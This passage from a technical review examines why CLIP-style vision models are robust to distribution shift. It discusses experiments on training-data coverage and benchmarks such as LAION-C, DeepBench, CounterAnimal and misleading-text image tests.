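Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on every style. However, the models failed on the rough doodles in DomainNet's quickdraw images even after training on all the other styles. The paper's analysis suggests that doodles share too few of the models' internal features with those styles.

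Surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes (third row) made the model slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. If it has only seen sketches of clocks and chairs, for example, it treats being a sketch as evidence for those classes and labels sketches of dogs as clocks or chairs. Sketches of objects that are not among the possible answers cannot cause this mistake, and adding them raised accuracy by 6.8 points compared with using no sketches.

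This fits the 2023 pruning result. LAION has sketches of a huge range of objects, so removing the sketches most similar to the test images still leaves the model plenty of others to learn the style from.

### Language, size or data?

All of this assumes that the training images are what matters, but CLIP also differs from ImageNet classifiers in its captions, loss function, prompts and training set size. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these possible explanations for CLIP's robustness one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

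"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of language by training on the same images with either captions or class labels. It paired 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, then trained one model on this text with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, far below the trend for OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

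Fang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. They trained a model on 14.8 million YFCC100M images without captions, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on 1.7 million of the images, which they labelled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

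Other results ruled out the remaining candidates:

- **Training set size:** earlier studies had trained on random subsets of the same data, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.
- **Loss function:** models trained on ImageNet with similar contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.
- **Prompts:** in over a hundred experiments, some prompts seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy.

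Effective robustness can make an inaccurate model look robust. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 predicts a negative accuracy for a model that guesses at random, so such a model would appear to have about 20 points of effective robustness. Fang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with a mix of CLIP's answers and random ones that had the same loss of accuracy.

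They concluded that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. They did not say which property of the distribution matters. The 2024 experiment gives part of the answer for renditions.

The evidence that language supervision adds little to robustness is weaker than the evidence that the training data matter. The models in these experiments were weak, with ImageNet accuracies of around 30% to 50% in the main comparisons, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question whether the loss, the data or the captions make CLIP robust. In the 2025 experiments with mixed styles, ordinary classifiers became more robust as the training styles became more varied, but CLIP stayed consistently ahead. One possible reason is that a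 caption can mention the style ("a sketch of a dog") while a class label cannot, so captions may help more when the training data contain many styles. Fang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet images could not have detected this effect because nearly all of those images are photographs.

### From retrained models to deployed ones

The largest training set in the 2024 experiment has 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that the result should hold at larger scales, because the accuracy ratio between models trained with and without renditions barely changed from 4 million images to 57 million. This is good evidence that the result would hold with a few times more data, but weaker evidence that it would hold for models trained on billions of images, which might learn more about shape from photographs alone.

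Errors by the domain classifier probably make the measured effect too small. On held-out LAION images, 95% of those accepted as natural were natural. If that holds for all of LAION-Natural, nearly three million of its images are ambiguous or renditions, and some of the 17.8% accuracy on renditions may come from them. The method also only works for domains that people can define and label. Renditions are one such domain, but nobody has a comparable definition for the photographs in ImageNet-A, which have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

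The experiments also used LAION, which differs from OpenAI's training data. CLIP ViT-B/32 has about 63% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on either one, but the LAION model is more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch (49.4% against 42.3%) and OpenAI's is more accurate on ImageNet-A (31.4% against 21.6%). Removing renditions from OpenAI's data might therefore reduce accuracy by a different amount than it did with LAION. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that experiment, because OpenAI hasn't published the data, and the developers of most current models don't publish theirs either.

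Making a trained model forget a style would avoid retraining, but is hard to do cleanly. When Son and colleagues trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell by 11.7 points compared with a control model. Its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch, less than the 3.2 points it lost on ImageNet photographs. The training removed something CLIP had learned about DomainNet, but apparently not its general ability to recognise sketches.

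### Is training on every style a fair way to become robust?

One response to these findings is that they don't matter much in practice. Someone who wants to sort a collection of drawings needs a model that recognises drawings, whether it learned to do so from drawings or from photographs. Wide coverage also has little downside. In the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point and more than doubled accuracy on renditions. On this view, collecting varied data is a legitimate way to make a model robust, and it has worked better than most earlier special training methods.

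That argument is right about the kinds of image that the training data cover. CLIP's score on ImageNet-Sketch is a reasonable guide to its performance on similar sketches, provided that copies of the test images in the training data did not inflate the score. The overlap checks suggest that such copies contributed little.

The retraining experiments test how a model will do on a kind of image that its developers did not collect, such as images from a new medical scanner or a camera in an unfamiliar place. A score on sketches is weak evidence of this. For example, in the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in the training data. CLIP classified only 88% of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier that works directly on the pixels. They wrote that CLIP tries to avoid the problem of generalisation by naively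 hoping that its training data will cover everything.

Older test sets can no longer show whether models trained on web data generalise to kinds of images they have not seen. *LAION-C* (2025) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as evidence that datasets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M, and argues that web-trained models need test images of kinds that are not already online.

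## Test sets built for models trained on web data

*LAION-C* creates test images that are not already online by distorting 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set in six ways, each at five strengths, for a total of 131,040 images. Models choose among only 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

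| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Best person | EVA-G | CLIP ViT-L/14 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar colour | 58.0 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured lines | 55.3 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.7 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
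| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Adds 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares | 40.4 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | Adds 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 | 22.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 54.1 |

EVA-G is a large image model trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Both EVA-G and the CLIP model were then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, so the CLIP column does not show zero-shot accuracy. The GPT-4o column shows results for a version from August 2024, which are now only of historical interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same period, averaged 50.2%.

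### Why blur no longer counts as unfamiliar

ImageNet-C's noise, blur and compression were new to networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. Blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so models trained on web data have already seen many of them. *LAION-C* supports this by reporting that a search of the LAION web dataset for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions turned up similar images. It also reports that models scored much higher on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C than on the LAION-C dataset.

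The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their embeddings:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance from LAION's images is about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C.

The difference in accuracy is the weakest evidence of the three, because a distortion can also be hard simply because it destroys information. The stickers, for example, cover 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. The FID shows that LAION-C's images are unusual on average, but not that similar images are absent from the web. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular styles online, and the code for the glitches follows a public program for making glitch art. These two distortions are therefore probably rare on the web rather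 than absent.

### People and models

The human scores come from 19 students. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 pictures and apparently saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one. The "best person" is the highest scorer for each distortion, which slightly favours humans. The average person scored 47.0%.

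*LAION-C* concludes that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. This is true of the overall average, but EVA-G's lead comes from three of the six distortions. It averages 77.2% on those three, compared with 46.5% for the best observers. On mosaics, lines and glitches, it averages 57.7% and they average 64.0%. Without the checkerboard distortion, CLIP's overall lead of 2.6 points would become a deficit of about four points.

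The paper suggests that models may also do well on the stickers because they use whatever background remains visible, though relying on background would count against them on other tests. For example, a model might answer "boat" because it sees water around a hidden object. This would explain how a model can beat people when almost none of the object is visible.

A comparison of individual mistakes also suggests that models and people solve the task differently. The paper measures error consistency:

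$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each observer is right on 60% of images, $p_e$ is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. If $p_o$ is 70%, $\kappa$ is then about 0.38. Between models and people, $\kappa$ never rises much above 0.4.

### Rankings, tuning and shelf life

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between LAION-C and ImageNet-C is 0.66 across 40 models, so the two benchmarks order about one in six pairs of models differently. The comparison includes only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and leaving out weak models tends to lower the correlation. It also uses all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in the number of classes.

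According to the paper, LAION-C also separates models better than older sets do, with a standard deviation of about 27 points across nine models compared with about 10. The 27 points probably include differences between distortions or their strengths. Four of the models in the paper's main results were trained on LAION's captions, and their overall scores range from 36.4% to 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only 10 points.

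LAION-C was partly tuned to be difficult. Its makers chose distortions that challenged current models in early tests, then set their highest strength so that either people or a ViT-B model would do no better than guessing. A larger model, ViT-H, still scored 47% on the strongest glitch distortions and 57% on the strongest checkerboard distortions.

The distortions will stay unfamiliar only until developers train models on them. To check that the task was solvable, the team trained ViT-H on 336,000 distorted ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for shapes and stickers. The code is public, so any developer could do the same training. The team asks them not to, but outsiders cannot check whether developers comply when a model's training data are secret.

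### Corruptions chosen by a language model

LAION-C's distortions are strange on purpose, and a hospital or car maker may never meet one. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, took the opposite approach with DeepBench, which applies ordinary corruptions that suit a particular use. It works as follows:

1. The tester describes the use in a few sentences.
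2. GPT-4o receives the description and a list of 16 corruptions, such as rain, shadow, rotation and motion blur, and picks the suitable ones.
3. After ten runs, a majority vote decides which corruptions to keep.
4. The software applies them at several strengths and measures how the model's answers change.

The six built-in areas are driving, food photographs, factory parts, medical images, faces and satellite images. If the tester has no labels, DeepBench can still measure how often a corruption changes the model's answer. For $K$ corrupted versions $c_k(x)$ of an image $x$, the flip probability is

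$$\text{FP}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[f(c_k(x)) \neq f(x)\big]$$

A model that gives the same answer for every image never flips, so the measure needs some check on accuracy alongside it.

CLIP ViT-L/14 had the lowest corruption error in all six areas, ahead of SigLIP and ALIGN, two similar models from Google. The SigLIP model was smaller, which may partly explain its higher error. The ranking also depends on the measure. On driving images, CLIP's errors increased least under corruption, and ALIGN's increased about ten times as much. Yet CLIP changed its answers more often than either of the other models. ALIGN could also remain more accurate than CLIP despite its larger increase in errors, because it starts at 86% accuracy on these images and CLIP at 74%. If a corruption lowered CLIP's accuracy by one point and ALIGN's by ten, ALIGN would still be ahead.

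The baseline is uncertain because two comparisons give different clean accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14 on medical images. One gives 97%. The other gives 85%, but lists a separate version with the QuickGELU activation function at 97%. OpenAI's code uses QuickGELU, so the 85% may come from running the same weights with the wrong activation function.

DeepBench uses GPT-4o to choose which corruptions to apply, and this distinctive step is the hardest to verify. Koddenbrock and colleagues checked that the choices were stable over ten runs and followed obvious rules, such as no rain in medical images. But stable choices can still be wrong, and the team wrote the rules themselves. Nobody compared the chosen corruptions with pictures from real hospitals or factories. GPT-4o also cannot choose a problem that is missing from the list of corruptions, such as a change of scanner.

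The prompt adds to the doubt because it is a request for "data augmentation" recommendations, meaning ways to alter training images so that a model learns better. Alterations that help training need not occur in practice. For example, GPT-4o recommended mirroring faces because this makes a dataset more varied. The published medical prompt describes X-rays of arthritic knees, but models in the medical test must tell apart eight types of image, including dental X-rays and breast ultrasound.

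DeepBench avoids the problem of choosing corruptions according to which models fail on them. However, web-trained models have already seen most of the kinds of corruption it uses, so it is useful to a buyer who wants to know how well a model handles rain but gives little information about performance on unfamiliar images.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the ImageNet variants expose the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models and may miss those of CLIP. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, tests reliance on spurious features, which often accompany a class without being part of it, as snow accompanies polar bears. It contains unaltered photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. The common group shows each animal in its usual surroundings,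 such as a polar bear on snow, and the counter group shows it somewhere plausible but less usual, such as on dirt. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The gap is 15.0 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Wang, Lin and colleagues found gaps in CLIP models with different encoders and training data, though larger models and better data reduced the gaps. They also argue from theory that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection. This makes sense because if most pictures captioned "polar bear" contain snow, recognising snow helps match pictures with captions.

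They report that the same backgrounds have little influence on ImageNet-trained models. The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, makes the stronger claim that those models are more robust than CLIP. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the groups were chosen. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a blog post, describes the easy group as animals that CLIP models classify correctly and the hard group as ones they are likely to get wrong. If CLIP's results influenced the choice of backgrounds, the test is biased against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50. Such a choice would also favour photographs that are hard for CLIP for reasons other than the background.

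A different test gave the opposite ranking. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that contribute unusually strongly to a class, and inspected what they respond to. It combined the spurious cues found this way with 50 already known from ImageNet. These cues affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers. Whether CLIP relies on spurious features more than other models therefore depends on which features the test includes.

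### Is the background to blame?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from backgrounds. If backgrounds cause the whole gap, it should disappear when they do. The test has four steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines every object in the photograph.
2. For each outline, the software paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges it.
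3. CLIP classifies each of the resulting pictures.
4. A selection rule decides which picture shows the animal, and CLIP's answer for that picture counts.

The main selection rule uses the correct label and keeps whichever picture gets the highest CLIP probability for the true class. An alternative rule needs no label and keeps the picture for which five CLIP models give the most confident predictions on average. The team also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline as an extra input and focuses on the outlined area without losing the background.

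| Model | Treatment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Original photographs | 15.0 |
| | Grey background, chosen with the label | 8.5 |
| | Grey background, chosen without the label | 8.8 |
| AlphaCLIP | Original photographs | 17.0 |
| | Focus on the animal, chosen with the label | 15.2 |
| | Focus on the animal, chosen without the label | 16.4 |

Greying the background narrowed CLIP's gap by 43%. It hardly changed the gap for two models trained on other web datasets, which remained around 10 points for one and 6 for the other. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are a factor, but that the counter photographs may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points.

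Choosing with the true label gives CLIP an advantage on both groups, but the rule without labels gives almost the same gap, so the label does not explain the result. Higher accuracy can also shrink a gap without changing how much harder one group is. AlphaCLIP's error rate fell from 21.0% to 15.6% on the common group and from 38.0% to 30.8% on the counter group. This narrowed the gap, but the ratio of the counter group's error rate to the common group's rose from 1.8 to 2.0.

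Some of the remaining 8.5 points may still be due to the background, because the outlines may be worse for animals that are hard to see against unusual surroundings. Rubinstein and colleagues checked 100 pictures from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the rule had picked something other than the bird in only five. But pasted birds are probably easier to outline than a lizard among rocks.

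An animal's appearance can also vary with its surroundings. Ptarmigans are white in winter and brown in summer, so one photographed on snow looks different from one photographed on grass even with the background removed. Light, distance and pose may differ too. Distance could also distort the estimate in the other direction, because cropping enlarges small animals, and some of the 43% may come from that. Cropping the photographs without greying them would show how much.

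So the test supports the claim that CounterAnimal's gap reflects more than reliance on backgrounds. CLIP does still rely on them, as a test with the object held fixed shows. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% against water and 70.1% against land. Accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% against land and 90.5% against water. The same cut-out birds were used each time, so the scene must have caused the drops of 18.2 and 8.6 points, though pasted pictures look less natural than photographs.

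### Newer tests of the same problem

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends the fixed-object idea to 33 ImageNet classes, from chimpanzees to submarines, and shows every class against the same set of generated backgrounds. This separates the effect of the object from that of its surroundings, if the generated images look natural. Testers can also easily generate new backgrounds once the old ones have appeared in models' training data.

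In May 2026, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, reused CounterAnimal, Waterbirds and ImageNet-C to test repairs. The idea is to find a direction $v$ in the embedding space that stands for an unwanted concept, such as a background or a watermark, and remove it from the embedding $h$:

$$\bar h = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

A good repair restores accuracy on images with the concept without affecting other images. The team measured restored accuracy only on artificial pairs, in which each image has a version with the concept and a version without it. Natural photographs have no such counterparts, which also caused the dispute over CounterAnimal. On CounterAnimal and other natural sets, the team measured how well a direction detects the concept and how much removing that direction damages results on images without the concept. Even the methods that separated a concept most cleanly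 did some damage.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), also from May, turns CounterAnimal into a harder test for classifiers built on top of CLIP. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains the classifier on images that show one class only on snow and the other only on grass. Most test images swap these backgrounds, and a classifier that learned only the background would get nearly all of the swapped images wrong. The test measures what a new classifier learns from CLIP's embeddings, so its results do not apply directly to zero-shot CLIP.

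All of CounterAnimal's photographs come from a public website, so future web datasets may well contain them. The gap already varies with the training data. A large CLIP model trained on DFN-5B, a filtered web dataset, has a gap of about 6 points, less than half that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The model may rely less on backgrounds, or its training data may just include more animals in unusual places.

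### Pictures with misleading text

Writing on photographs can mislead CLIP, probably because web captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture. *From What to How* found that CLIP did much worse than linear classifiers on images with writing in them, but better on images with other spurious cues. More detailed prompts improved CLIP's performance, especially on images with writing.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 audit of 22 models that included pictures of objects labelled with the wrong name. One of the test sets, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, with a wrong name physically attached to each object. Another consists of ImageNet photographs with wrong class names added by computer. The audit also used ImageNet-A and LangAdv, a set of generated animal pictures.

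LangAdv comes from a search for prompts that make an image generator produce misleading pictures, such as green dogs wearing clothes on a foggy day. The search starts with 20 prompts per animal and, over eight rounds, combines and changes the most successful ones. Success means a high share of generated pictures that a target classifier $f$ gets wrong:

$$\text{ASR}(p) = \frac{\#\{f(G(p)) \neq y\}}{\#\{G(p)\}}$$

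Here $G(p)$ is the set of pictures generated from prompt $p$, and $y$ is the animal they should show. The search also rewards pictures with high CLIP similarity to the correct animal's name. LangAdv is therefore tuned to be hard for the target classifier, and models that resemble it are likely to do worst. CLIP's accuracy fell to 38.25% on these pictures, its largest drop in the audit.

SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google, did best in nearly every classification test. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason. For ImageNet-A, another possible reason is that the training data included the test pictures, which had been online for years when Google trained SigLIP 2.

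The audit left BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model, out of the classification tests because it is not designed for them. When outlining objects, BLIP-2 was less sensitive to misleading text than other models, but its outlines were generally poor. SigLIP 2 was also the most stable at answering questions about pictures, but the team tested it in a complete system with the language model Gemma 2, while they attached only a small question-answering network to CLIP. SigLIP 2's stability may therefore come from the language model as much as from the image encoder.

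The test sets with misleading text may stay useful the longest. More web data won't necessarily make them easier, because their difficulty doesn't come from an unusual kind of picture, and training on captions will continue to favour models that read text in images. New examples are also easy to make, since anyone can print a wrong name on a photograph.

### Does resistance to pixel attacks carry over?

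Six of the 22 models in the audit were CLIP models fine-tuned against pixel attacks, four with FARE and two with TeCoA. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below ordinary CLIP, despite comparable accuracy on ImageNet itself. Jia and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make models more vulnerable to natural hard cases.

The audit compares six fine-tuned models with three OpenAI models as groups, not as matched pairs, so some of the difference could come from encoder size. It also included no pixel attacks, so it shows the drawback of the training but not the benefit.

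The comparison by Xing and colleagues, described earlier, fills both gaps. With the same encoder throughout, PMG-AFT made CLIP far more resistant to pixel attacks on ImageNet but reduced its clean accuracy on ImageNet-A by more than half.

Ordinary classifiers show a similar pattern. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models on images that lack the usual spurious cues for their class. ResNets trained against pixel attacks had the lowest effective robustness.

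The training objectives help explain the lack of benefit. FARE trains its encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings. If it did so perfectly, a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" on a sticker would get the same embedding as before, and CLIP's mistake would remain. FARE is unlikely to beat CLIP on such pictures, because errors in copying are more likely to lower accuracy than raise it. TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels, so it could in principle learn to ignore writing, but few ImageNet photographs show the name of a wrong class.

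The failures may also have different causes inside the model. Jia and colleagues switched off CLIP's attention heads one at a time. These small units control which parts of an image the model combines. Certain heads responded strongly to the writing in pictures with misleading text. The researchers found no such pattern for ImageNet-A or LangAdv, and they describe those failures as more diffuse. A repair that targets a few heads might therefore help with misleading text but not with the images in those two datasets.

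Robustness to small pixel perturbations carries over to some extent between kinds of image. Training with PMG-AFT on photographs also made the model more robust to these perturbations on drawings and artwork, but it did not help the model recognise hard, unattacked images.
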